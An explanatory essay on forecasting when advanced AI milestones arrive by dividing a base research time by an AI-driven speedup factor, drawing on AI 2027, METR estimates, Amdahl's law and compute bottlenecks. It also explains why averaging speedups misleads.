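# Forecasting AI arrival dates with a probability distribution over research speedups

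## How a research speedup turns into an arrival date

AI companies use their own systems to write code and run experiments, and much of that work goes into building the next system. This makes progress hard to forecast, because extending the past trend assumes that research will continue at its old pace, when AI may be speeding it up. One solution is to estimate how long human researchers would take to reach a milestone without AI, then divide that time by an estimate of how many times faster AI makes the work. Adding the result to a known start date gives an arrival date.

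The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used this method in the research behind AI 2027, its April 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating code to outclassing humans at everything within about a year. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) sets out the calculation. Davidson and Houlden at Forethought, a research organisation, built a related model of a software intelligence explosion, a burst of progress in which AI improves AI software without extra computing power. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, works on the same quantities and has tried to measure the speedup inside a company.

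### The division

The base time of a milestone is how long it would take to reach without AI help on the research. The speedup factor is how many times faster research goes with AI help than without it. At a factor of 5, one week of research with AI produces as much progress as five weeks without. Calendar time is how long the milestone actually takes to reach with the speedup.

calendar time = base time / speedup factor

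So ten years of work at 5x takes two years. At 2x it takes five years, and at 20x it takes six months.

The speedup can change during the work. Suppose AI makes the first half of those ten years of work go 5 times faster and, because better systems arrive midway, the second half 10 times faster. The first half then takes a year and the second takes six months. Likewise, if the speedup changes continuously, the milestone arrives when the speedup, added up over calendar time, equals the base time (∫s(t)dt = B). Kokotajlo and Lifland simulate this by estimating the speedup at two neighbouring milestones and letting it rise exponentially from one value to the other.

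Research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and a forecast has to account for that. Kokotajlo and Lifland do so in the base time. Their speedup factor allows for a shortage of computing power for experiments, but not for the dwindling supply of easy ideas. This is easy to get wrong, and the same group did so in a companion model of when coding would be automated. Its replacement, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), explains that the old model let a constant 2x speedup double the growth rate of software efficiency forever, as if each gain took no more effort than the last. Correcting this, along with lowering the estimates of how much early AI systems help, made the median date about two years later.

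### The milestones

A base time needs a defined start and end. In the AI 2027 takeoff forecast, the start is the arrival of the superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as a company's best coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Kokotajlo and Lifland require that the company, using 5% of its computing power, be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, and that each agent finish coding tasks in, on average, a thirtieth of the time the top coder needs. Coding here includes building and running experiments, but not research taste, their term for the skill of choosing which experiments to run and working out what the results mean.

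A superhuman AI researcher also has research taste. It does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, again 30 times faster and in 30 times the numbers. The forecast then covers a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better than any human at AI research, and then artificial superintelligence, which is vastly better than any human at every cognitive task.

The base time between the coder and the researcher is how long a company that has just built a superhuman coder would take to build a superhuman AI researcher if it could not use the coder for research. The company keeps the same hardware and the same number of human researchers, and it cannot train anything with more computation than the coder took. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the base time depends on what the coder still lacks. It may lack nothing, in which case the base time is zero. It may need new training environments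 that teach the missing skills, and training in them may take so much computation that the company first has to find more efficient algorithms. Or the company may first have to solve a scientific problem, such as how to learn from little data. They give each case a probability and a duration, and they acknowledge that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

The group has since adopted an easier coding milestone, which doesn't require an AI to be 30 times faster than a human. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model uses a more exact definition: if the AI were placed in a company today with 5% of the computing power, it would get as much coding done without any humans as the human coders would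 without any AI.

AI Futures Project first dated this milestone from METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of the coding tasks an AI can complete, measured in human working time. METR was not convinced by that use of its data. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) says that a single parameter, which governs whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The note argues that even rough estimates of uplift, the help that AI gives to people's work, would constrain the date better. If so, an estimate of the speedup is useful for more than the last step of the division.

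The definition of the superhuman AI researcher has changed too. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI ones than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. This definition drops the earlier requirements of 30-fold speed and 30-fold numbers. Forecasts of this milestone made in April 2025 and late 2026 therefore refer to different systems, and the one defined in the older forecast is harder to build. Part of the difference between the two forecast dates probably comes from this change in definition.

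### What the AI 2027 multiplier compares

AI 2027 calls the speedup factor the AI R&D progress multiplier, and the AI Futures Project now calls it AI R&D uplift. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it by comparing two hypothetical versions of the leading AI company. One uses AI to improve its algorithms as it normally would, and the other does that work without any post-2024 AI. If the second needs N weeks to match one week of the first's progress, the multiplier is N.

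Neither company is allowed to add much computing power. The authors suggest a limit of about 1%, which is enough to test a better algorithm but little else. The multiplier therefore applies only to software progress, meaning gains from better algorithms, data and training methods. The authors think about half of current AI progress comes from growth in the computing power used for training. If that growth continues at its usual rate, a multiplier of 5 makes AI as a whole improve about three times as fast, because half of the progress speeds up fivefold and the other half does not speed up.

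The company without AI help may still run experiments on AI systems and use them to generate training data, since researchers need AI systems to study. It may not let them improve the training process or choose, design and carry out the experiments. It also has the staff that past hiring trends would have given it, whatever the real company does. Without that rule, a company could raise its multiplier by laying off researchers it no longer needed, even if its AI hadn't changed. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that these conditions seem inelegant and ask for better ones.

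Every estimate of the research speedup is an inference, because no company runs a copy of itself without AI for comparison.

### Several years of progress in one

People often state a speedup as time compression, meaning an amount of past progress that fits into a shorter period. Davidson frames his forecasts this way, for instance as three years of normal AI progress in one year.

A claim such as "three years of progress in one year" needs a reference rate, such as the 2020–2024 rate, because AI has not improved at a steady pace. If an index of AI capability rises 10 points a year in one period and 20 points a year in the next, a later year that adds 60 points contains six years of progress at the older rate and three at the newer one. The claim also needs to specify the kind of progress it counts. If software has supplied half of past progress and computing power stops growing, three years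 of total progress in one year requires six years' worth of software progress in that year.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a current example, and it draws on internal data from the company that makes the Claude models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks close to twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's description of this as "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year". The estimate depends on the reference period, and METR cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the speedup look larger.

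METR's figure of 2 compares Anthropic's pace now with its earlier pace, whatever the reasons for the change, so using it in the formula as a speedup factor would also be a mistake. A speedup factor compares the current pace with what it would be now without AI's help. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues infer from the two figures that the AI speedup is about 1.7.

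### Medians, intervals and shapes

Nobody knows the base time or the speedup factor precisely, so forecasters give each a probability distribution over its possible values. The true value is equally likely to be above or below the median. Other percentiles work the same way. If the 10th percentile of an arrival date is 2028, there is a 10% chance of arrival by then. An 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, leaving a 10% chance on each side. Some forecasters give 90% intervals instead, which are wider for the same beliefs, so a forecaster with a wider interval isn't necessarily less confident.

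The median arrival date need not be in the middle of the forecast interval. According to AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland's overall timeline in December 2025 had its 10th percentile in mid-2027, its median in mid-2032 and its 90th percentile in 2085. The median was therefore five years after the 10th percentile and more than fifty years before the 90th.

People tend to misjudge a speedup by a factor rather than by a fixed amount. Someone whose middle guess is 5 may well find 10 and 2.5 about equally surprising, although 10 is twice as far from 5. The lognormal distribution suits such beliefs because the logarithm of the uncertain quantity follows a bell curve, which makes equal ratios above and below the median equally likely. If the logarithm has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the median is e^μ and the 80% interval runs from e^(μ−1.28σ) to e^(μ+1.28σ). A lognormal with a median of 5 and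 a 90th percentile of 10 therefore has its 10th percentile at 2.5. A lognormal never goes below zero and has a long upper tail. In this example, the chance of a speedup above 20 is about one in 200.

Kokotajlo and Lifland use a lognormal distribution for the base time from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, with a median of 4 years and an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years. They have to add the chance that the wait is zero separately, because a lognormal cannot produce a zero.

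A log-uniform distribution also works in ratios, but it has a fixed minimum and maximum and spreads probability evenly across the doublings between them. If the limits are 2 and 32, the range contains four doublings, each with a quarter of the probability, and the median is 8. An ordinary uniform distribution with the same limits would have a median of 17 and give only a 7% chance to speedups between 2 and 4, which is an odd assumption. The drawback of the log-uniform is that it gives zero probability to anything outside its limits, so it treats a speedup of 33 as no more possible than one of 3,000.

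Suppose again that the work would take ten years without a speedup, and that this base time is certain. A speedup with a median of 5 and an 80% interval of 2.5 to 10 then gives a median wait of two years and an 80% interval of one to four years. Higher speedups produce shorter waits, so the 90th percentile of the speedup corresponds to the 10th percentile of the wait.

### When the clock starts

Converting a waiting time into a date requires a starting date. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as it does in their scenario, and count forward from there. Their later dates are therefore conditional on the coder arriving in that month. An unconditional forecast would also have to account for the coder arriving at other times or never arriving.

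The takeoff forecast's July 2027 median for the superhuman AI researcher is conditional, and it is not the date its authors expected. AI Futures Project later noted that Kokotajlo's own median for the superhuman coder at that stage was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030.

In the AI Futures Model, an early automated coder tends to be followed by fast progress, partly because some of the same parameters affect both, so one can't simply shift the whole forecast by a year or three. Kokotajlo is not sure that this link is right. He suspects that a late arrival might lead to a very fast takeoff, because so much computing power would have accumulated by then.

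The takeoff forecast also assumes no increase in training compute, which by itself tends to make its predicted waits too long. Lifland and colleagues now expect the superhuman AI researcher, under the newer definition, sometime in 2027, but they assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive has publicly called for such a slowdown, The Indian Express reports, so readers who think one is likely have reason to expect a later date.

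## Why a single multiplier gives a misleading forecast

A forecaster who is unsure of the speedup might average the possible values and divide the base time by the result. This makes the wait look too short. Suppose a milestone has a base time of 12 years and the speedup is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 12. The average speedup is 6, which gives a wait of 2 years. But the possible waits are 6 years, 3 years and 1 year, which average about 3.3 years. The milestone arrives within 2 years only if the speedup is 12, so there is a two in three chance that it comes later than forecast.

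The mistake arises because equal increases in the speedup save less and less time. Raising the speedup from 2 to 4 cuts the wait by three years. Raising it from 4 to 12 cuts the wait by only two more, although that increase is four times as large. The value of 12 therefore raises the average speedup a lot but shortens the average wait only a little.

### The average that works

The single multiplier that gives the correct average wait is the harmonic mean of the speedups, which is 1 divided by the average of their reciprocals. In the example, it is 3 / (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/12) = 3.6, so the average wait is 12 / 3.6, or about 3.3 years.

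The harmonic mean of a set of positive numbers is never larger than their ordinary average, so the error always goes the same way. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages and curves. A graph of waiting time against speedup bends upwards, so a straight line between any two points on it lies above the curve. For a fixed base time it follows that

average wait = base time × average of (1 / speedup) ≥ base time / average speedup

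The average wait equals the wait at the average speedup only if the speedup is certain. Suppose the research would take 12 years without a speedup, and the speedup is equally likely to be 1 or 11. The average speedup is 6, which gives a forecast of 2 years. But the wait is either 12 years or about 1.1 years, so the average wait is about 6.5 years.

The result still holds when the base time is uncertain, as long as the base time is unrelated to the speedup. The average wait is then the average base time multiplied by the average of 1/speedup. If AI helps least with the milestones that would take humans longest, the average wait is longer than this.

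Dividing by the ordinary average speedup is correct when the speedup fluctuates during the work. Suppose it switched every week among 2, 4 and 12, spending equal time at each. Researchers would make six weeks of normal progress in an average week and finish 12 years of work in 2 years. But most of the uncertainty about AI speedups concerns conditions that last. For example, nobody knows how badly a shortage of computing power for experiments will slow research, and if it slows research badly, it will probably do so month after month, with no fast weeks to make up for the slow ones.

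### Medians and the lognormal case

Dividing by the median speedup is safer. In the example, the median speedup is 4, so the median wait is 12 / 4 = 3 years. This works for any distribution of speedups when the base time is known. A larger speedup always gives a shorter wait, so the middle speedup gives the middle wait.

If the speedup is lognormal, with median m and a spread of σ in its logarithm, and the base time is B, the wait is lognormal too. Its median is B/m, whatever the spread. Its mean is (B/m) × exp(σ²/2), so the average wait rises as the forecaster becomes less sure. The average speedup rises by the same factor, and dividing by it gives (B/m) × exp(−σ²/2), which falls. Here are the results for a base time of ten years and a median speedup of 5:

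| 80% interval for the speedup | Median wait | Mean wait | Base time / average speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2.5 to 10 | 2 years | 2.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 1.25 to 20 | 2 years | 3.6 years | 1.1 years |

If a forecaster divides by the average speedup, being more uncertain about the speedup makes the forecast date earlier. In the last row, this method gives a forecast of 1.1 years, but the chance that the milestone arrives within that time is only about 30%.

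The mean wait can also mislead, because it depends heavily on the longest waits. If there is any chance that the milestone never arrives, the mean is infinite. Kokotajlo and Lifland give artificial superintelligence a median date of April 2028, but their 80% interval runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. A mean date for that forecast would depend almost entirely on the latest dates, for which there is the least evidence. The median, along with the chance of arrival by particular dates, is more useful.

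### What the median leaves out

Even a correct median gives little information about the chance that AI will barely speed up research. With a base time of ten years, a forecaster who expects a speedup of 5 and gets 1.5 waits nearly seven years instead of two. An error of the same ratio in the other direction, a speedup of about 17, shortens the wait by only 1.4 years. There is also reason to give low speedups substantial weight. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a critique of AI 2027, argues that surprises are more likely to slow a complicated plan than to speed it up, and that people underestimate this even when they know about it. The AI 2027 model includes terms for unexpected delays, but the critic isn't sure whether they are large enough. Using a distribution doesn't settle that question, but it does require the forecaster to assign a probability to a small speedup.

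In the 12-year example, the median and mean waits are both at least three years, but there is a one in three chance that the milestone arrives in just one year. A government that needs two years to prepare would then be late. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that safety and security policies assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. They reason that meeting a dangerous capability unprepared is far worse than building the means to evaluate AI systems too soon.

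Sarma and colleagues also give the case against planning too heavily for early arrival. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over new ones and discourage research without anyone noticing the loss, and appeals to catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precaution. Their solution is to favour investments that are useful whenever advanced AI arrives, such as technical expertise in government, and to set conditions in advance for reconsidering the rest. Precautionary reasoning needs some such limit, and a planner can't apply one without knowing which early dates are plausible. Exact probabilities matter less, and they advise planners not to spend time debating them.

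An average can also hide disagreement. If half of the experts think the speedup will be 2 and the other half think it will be 12, the average is 7, which none of them believes. With a 12-year base time, one group expects to wait six years and the other one year. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. The AI 2027 research contains a smaller disagreement. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate of the wait between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher was 0.3 years, while an aggregate of four forecasts from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, was 0.55 years.

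Keeping the possible speedups separate also shows how a forecast should change as time passes. Suppose a year goes by in the 12-year example and the milestone hasn't arrived. That rules out a speedup of 12, leaving possible waits of 3 and 6 years from the start. Their average is 4.5 years, up from 3.3. The expected date is now more than a year later, and the only new evidence is that the milestone didn't arrive in the first year. A forecast can therefore move later even if the original contained no mistake.

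### A most likely year read as a date

When a distribution has a long upper tail, its most likely value, median and mean can be far apart. In the last row of the table, the most likely wait is about 0.6 years, the median is 2 years and the mean is 3.6. Someone who compared last year's most likely value with this year's median would report a delay even if the forecast had not changed.

Press coverage of AI 2027 made this kind of mistake in January 2026. The scenario put the arrival of superhuman AI in 2027, which Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* was Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. His median had moved later by the time of publication, but the whole team still considered 2027 close to the most likely year. The launch announcement, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, did not make this clear. Its summary gave a plain sequence of dates, with AI passing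 the human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028.

After the group published the AI Futures Model at the end of 2025, The Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his timeline. The Irish Examiner reprinted the article as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. According to a Romanian summary, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, the new forecast put autonomous AI coding in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence around 2034. The Guardian did mention that 2027 had been a "most likely" estimate and that other team members expected later dates, but it still compared the 2027 estimate with a different kind of number.

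On 27 January, AI Futures Project published a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). It explains that several newspapers had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the date the new model gives when every input is set to its median. Some had also treated that date as Kokotajlo's view, although the model's website used Lifland's inputs by default. The group accepted part of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs.

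Setting every input to its median doesn't always produce the median date. Suppose a forecast has two stages, each equally likely to take 1, 3 or 6 years, independently of the other. Adding the two medians gives 6 years, but the median of the nine possible totals is 7. A forecaster can estimate the median date with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records the resulting date. AI Futures Project warns that the two methods sometimes give significantly different answers.

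Comparing medians with medians shows a smaller change. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the group treats as AI that can match top human experts at nearly all cognitive work, was 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026. That is a delay of about two and a half years, whereas comparing 2027 with 2034 suggests seven. Lifland's median moved from 2031 to the start of 2035. The newspapers correctly reported that the forecasts had become later, but they greatly overstated the change.

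The mistake persisted into October, when Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. This misreports a most likely year as a median and a date for superintelligence as a date for AGI. By then the group had moved its dates slightly earlier (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

### The case for a single number

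The most obvious advantage of a single number is that other people can argue with it. Kokotajlo and Lifland published an estimate of 5 for the speedup from a superhuman coder, along with their reasoning. Second Thoughts could then reply that engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code, and that a speedup of 5 would require AI to automate much more than 80% of AI research and development or to help in some other way, such as choosing better experiments. Lifland said on AXRP that the whole scenario has a similar advantage, because a concrete story gives others a place to start disagreeing. A speedup of "somewhere between 1.25 and 20" is harder to dispute because almost any result would fit.

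A forecaster who publishes a distribution can also publish its median and the reasons for it, and critics can attack those just as they would attack a single number. They can also object that the distribution gives too little probability to a low speedup, which they couldn't do if the forecast gave only one number. A single number is also harder to test than it seems. If the forecast is a speedup of 5 and the actual speedup is 4, someone has to decide whether 5 was close enough, and that requires a range.

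A stronger argument is that uncertainty about the speedup hardly matters when the base time is much more uncertain. For independent lognormal quantities, the combined spread is √(σ_base² + σ_speedup²), which depends mostly on the larger of the two. Kokotajlo and Lifland's base time for the first step is 1.5 to 10 years, leaving out the chance that it is zero. They use a fixed speedup, so the 90th percentile of the wait is about 6.7 times the 10th. If the speedup is uncertain by a factor of 2 in either direction, that ratio rises to about 10.5. For the next step, from the superhuman to the superintelligent AI researcher, their base time is 2.3 to 380 years. If that distribution is roughly lognormal, the same uncertainty about the speedup raises the ratio from about 165 to about 200.

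A fixed multiplier does little harm to the forecast for the later step, but it makes the forecast for the earlier step noticeably too narrow. The earlier step also matters most to people with little time to prepare. Even where a single number is good enough, it should be the median speedup, not the average.

The most serious objection is that a distribution built on guesses can look more exact than it is. Smooth curves and percentiles resemble a measurement, even if someone chose the inputs by intuition. Sarma and colleagues rate specific timeline predictions as low in robustness, partly because such predictions have no track record. They also point out that wide distributions don't solve the problem, since the results remain highly sensitive to the assumptions.

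This is a good reason to distrust the details of a distribution, but it doesn't favour a single number. A forecast that uses only a speedup of 5 treats every other value as impossible, which is a far more exact claim than any interval. Forecasters should instead vary their guesses and check which conclusions still hold. In the 12-year example, suppose the chance of a speedup of 2 is one half instead of one third, and 4 and 12 each have a chance of one quarter. The average wait rises from 3.3 to 4 years, and the chance of arrival within two years falls from one third to one quarter. A forecaster who can't choose between those two sets of probabilities should report a chance of roughly 25% to 33%, and has no basis for a more precise figure.

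## From faster tasks to faster AI progress

People use "speedup" for at least four quantities, and the same AI system can score very differently on each. A forecaster therefore has to choose one before giving it a probability distribution.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, works through most of the conversions using a figure from Anthropic. The company's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The table uses his simplest assumptions, and the last row adds Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate that software accounts for about half of AI progress.

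| Quantity | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Task speedup | How much faster people do one kind of task, here coding | 8 |
| Labour output | How much more research work the staff produce | 2.8 |
| Software progress | How much faster algorithms, data and training methods improve | 1.8 |
| Total AI progress | How much faster AI improves, counting growth in computing power too | 1.4 |

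AI 2027's multiplier is a speedup of software progress. Dividing a base time by 8 because coding has become 8 times faster would give a wait less than a quarter as long as these assumptions imply.

### From tasks to labour

Amdahl's law, a rule that computer engineers use to work out how much a faster part speeds up a whole system, gives the simplest conversion from tasks to labour. Suppose AI makes a fraction f of the work almost instant, while people do the rest at their old speed. The job then takes 1 − f of the time it used to take, so

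speedup = 1 / (1 − f)

If the AI's share of the work becomes k times faster instead of instant, the speedup is 1 / (1 − f + f/k). Here are both versions, with k set to the 30-fold speed that AI 2027 requires of a superhuman coder:

| Share of the work AI speeds up | Speedup if that share is almost instant | Speedup if that share is 30 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 7.7 |
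| 99% | 100 | 23 |

Making AI infinitely fast instead of 30 times faster saves a lot of time if AI helps with 99% of the work, but very little if it helps with only half, because the human half already takes up nearly all the time.

Errors in f also matter more as f rises. An error of one percentage point changes the speedup by about 2% when f is 50% and by about 10% when f is 90%. If a forecaster puts f at 99% and the true figure is 98%, the speedup is 50-fold instead of 100-fold. Nobody can predict to within a percentage point how much of AI research a future system will handle, so an estimate of a 100-fold speedup based on f is imprecise.

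The errors are lopsided too. Suppose f is equally likely to be anywhere from 80% to 98%. The median speedup is about 9, and the 80% interval runs from 5.5 to 26. The share of the work that remains, 1 − f, is easier to work with. If research needed only labour, the wait would be the base time multiplied by 1 − f, so the average f would give the correct average wait. For a base time of ten years, the average wait would be 1.1 years.

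The fraction f is a share of the time the work took before AI, and is easy to confuse with the share of code that AI writes. An AI that writes all the code saves at most the time researchers used to spend writing it, and someone may still have to check the result. The formula supports Second Thoughts' objection to the speedup of 5, because automating 80% of the research produces that speedup only if the automated work takes no time and nothing else delays the remaining 20%.

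Forecasters disagree about whether f can reach 100%. In METR's simpler timelines model, f stays below 100%, so human work always limits the pace. AI Futures Project lets AI take over coding completely because it thinks it's unrealistic that humans would always remain better at some important coding tasks. Once no human work is left, 1 / (1 − f) has no finite value, and the pace depends on how fast the AI systems work and how much computing power they have.

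### When researchers change what they do

Amdahl's law assumes that researchers need the same mix of work after coding gets faster. But if code takes less time to write, a team may test an idea instead of arguing about it, or build tools that save time elsewhere. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Kwa compares code and other work at σ = 0 to left and right shoes, because extra code is useless without more of everything else. His formula for labour output then becomes Amdahl's law. At σ = 1, labour output is the coding speedup raised to the power of coding's original share of researchers' time.

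The choice of σ greatly affects the estimated speedup. If researchers spend half their time coding and coding becomes 30 times faster, their output rises to 1.9 times its original level at σ = 0, 2.9 times at σ = 0.5 and 5.5 times at σ = 1.

Kwa avoids much of this uncertainty by starting from how much code researchers produce, which reflects how they choose to spend their time, instead of how fast they write it. If code output rises eightfold and σ = 0.5, coding has become 23 times faster per hour, but researchers spend only 17% of their time on it because other work holds them back. Their total output rises 2.75-fold. If σ = 3, the same rise in code means coding is only about 4 times faster, but researchers spend 95% of their time on it, and their total output rises 3.07-fold. The two results are so close partly by luck, since the formula is least sensitive to σ when code output rises about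 7.4-fold.

An eightfold rise is also evidence against the strict form of Amdahl's law. If σ were 0, researchers who initially spent half their time coding could use at most twice as much code.

All of this depends on the new code being as useful as the old. Kwa notes that AI may write longer code to do the same job, and that researchers may produce code of little value because coding has become easy or fun. If AI-written code is 1.83 times as long, a rough estimate from an earlier METR trial, output rises by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.1 in a more detailed version of his model. His overall estimate is a factor of around 2.5, which would be higher if it included AI help with work other than coding. He says others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

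For simplicity, he also assumes that coding originally took 50% of the time, although he is unsure of that figure. In his simplest formula, eight times as much code would produce 2.3 times the output if coding's share were 40%, and 3.5 times if it were 60%. That range is wider than the one from varying σ, so a forecaster using this method should put a distribution on coding's share of time before putting one on σ.

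### The computing power that experiments need

Researchers test their ideas by running experiments, and experiments need computing power. If AI multiplies the labour at a company that has no more chips than before, each hour of labour has less computing power to work with. Extra workers also duplicate one another's efforts, and some steps have to happen in order. Forecasters often approximate these limits by making software progress proportional to labour raised to a power p, which is less than 1:

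software speedup = (increase in labour)^p

With p = 0.3, doubling the labour makes software progress 23% faster.

Davidson and Houlden give p a range of 0.15 to 0.6, with a median of 0.3. They consider replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, or 900 times as much labour in total. The table applies their range for p to that increase and to a much smaller one.

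| p | Software speedup from 3 times the labour | Software speedup from 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 7.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.9 | 59 |

This is only an illustration. Davidson and Houlden's model draws the initial speedup separately, from a range of 2 to 32, and uses p to calculate how quickly progress speeds up or slows down afterwards.

Uncertainty about p has a limited effect on the speedup when labour has only tripled, but with 900 times the labour, the highest value of p gives a speedup 21 times that of the lowest. By contrast, overestimating labour by a factor of two inflates the speedup by 23% when p = 0.3, however much labour there is. Forecasts about very capable systems therefore depend more on p than on the exact number of AI workers.

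Using a single exponent also assumes that having 30 times as many researchers is equivalent to having researchers work 30 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the two effects separately. They think making everyone 30 times faster would speed up software progress 7 times, an estimate based partly on researchers' guesses about working with less computing power. They think also having 30 times as many researchers would multiply that speedup by only 3, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6. These estimates correspond to exponents of about 0.57 for speed and 0.32 for numbers. Speed helps more because a faster researcher finishes a sequence of steps sooner, while extra researchers often have to wait for the previous step.

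To convert labour to software progress, Kwa uses exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power, which he takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. At those values, AI would have to raise researchers' output about 3.5 times to double the pace of software progress. If the company also had eight times the computing power, its research would go 5.1 times as fast, but AI's help would account for only a factor of 2. Using 5.1 as the speedup factor would therefore credit AI with the effect of the extra computing power.

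### Is there a ceiling?

With a power law, enough labour can produce any speedup, even on a fixed set of chips. If labour can't easily replace computing power, the speedup has a ceiling. The next table assumes that labour and computing power matter equally today and that only labour increases. The middle value of σ corresponds to the AI Futures Model's central estimate, as METR reports it.

| How easily labour replaces computing power | Speedup from 2 times the labour | Speedup from 900 times the labour |
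|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 (power law) | 1.41 | 30 |
| σ = 0.87 | 1.40 | 13 |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 |

The three assumptions imply nearly the same speedup in AI progress when research labour doubles, but speedups ranging from 2-fold to 30-fold when it rises 900-fold. Data from a company where AI has doubled researchers' output can therefore hardly distinguish between them. If a forecaster fits a curve to today's evidence and extends it to a superhuman AI researcher, the forecast depends mostly on the choice of curve.

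Inputs other than computing power for experiments could also run short. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) also consider human labour, data, and the computing power needed to run AI workers and to train new models. They warn that the effect of better AI on research may weaken over time as one of these inputs becomes scarce. The exponent p would then fall during the forecast period.

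Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how much more research a superhuman coder could get out of a fixed supply of chips. They guess that coding would become about 100 times faster but research only 5 times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. Most of the gain would come from using the chips better. A company could give all its computing power to its most important team for a while, since the team would have its next experiment ready almost as soon as the last one finished. They think this would contribute a factor of 1.5 to 3 to the speedup.

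Running smaller experiments where possible speeds up research by a factor of 1.2 to 2, and so does catching bugs and stopping failed runs early. More elaborate experiments contribute a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. Copies of the same AI may share blind spots, which could reduce the speedup by up to 20%. Multiplying these factors gives a speedup of 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. The forecasters settle on 5 and say their real uncertainty is wider than the interval.

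A good reason to distrust this calculation is that the same method gave Kokotajlo and Lifland a 417-fold speedup for the superhuman AI researcher. They thought this was too high and chose 25 instead, based mostly on surveys. Multiplying the individual gains may count some of the same improvement twice, since an experiment that is already small has less waste to remove. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the implausible result is a reason to lower their speedup estimate for the coder too.

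### From software to all AI progress

Effective compute, a common measure of total AI progress, is computing power multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Because the two are multiplied together, their growth rates add. If software has supplied half of past progress and now improves S times as fast, then

total speedup = (S + 1) / 2 if computing power keeps growing at its usual rate

total speedup = S / 2 if computing power stays fixed

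With a software speedup of 25, AI improves 13 times as fast if computing power keeps growing and 12.5 times as fast if it stops growing, so the growth hardly matters. It matters much more at low speedups. With the speedup of 1.8 from the opening example, AI improves 1.4 times as fast with the growth but only 0.9 times as fast without it, so a company could get real help from AI and still progress more slowly than before.

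The share of one half is a rough estimate. With a software speedup of 5 and continued growth in computing power, total progress is 2.2 times as fast if software supplies 30% of it and 3.8 times as fast if software supplies 70%. The two sources also may not be separable. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms have historically depended on growing computing power, so a long freeze in computing power might slow software too.

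A company's safety threshold can mean different things depending on whether it refers to software progress or total progress. Anthropic stated in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling the overall pace of its AI progress. Kwa interprets this as a statement about research, so he thinks a doubling would take about 3.5 times the researcher output. If the overall pace also includes gains from larger training runs, a doubling would require a threefold software speedup and more than 7 times the researcher output.

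Even the total may not describe the capabilities being forecast. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI code, from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could improve quickly while broad ones lag. That would delay artificial superintelligence, which needs broad capabilities, more than it would delay the superhuman AI researcher.

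### Newman's argument

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman (2025) objects to the size of the later multipliers. The base times in AI 2027 add up to more than a century of human work, which the forecast fits into a few years by letting the speedup rise from 5 to 2,000. Newman argues that such speedups are possible only if AI accelerates nearly every part of the research. By Amdahl's law, a 25-fold speedup allows at most 4% of the original work to continue at its old pace. For a 2,000-fold speedup, the limit is 0.05%, or about one hour in a working year.

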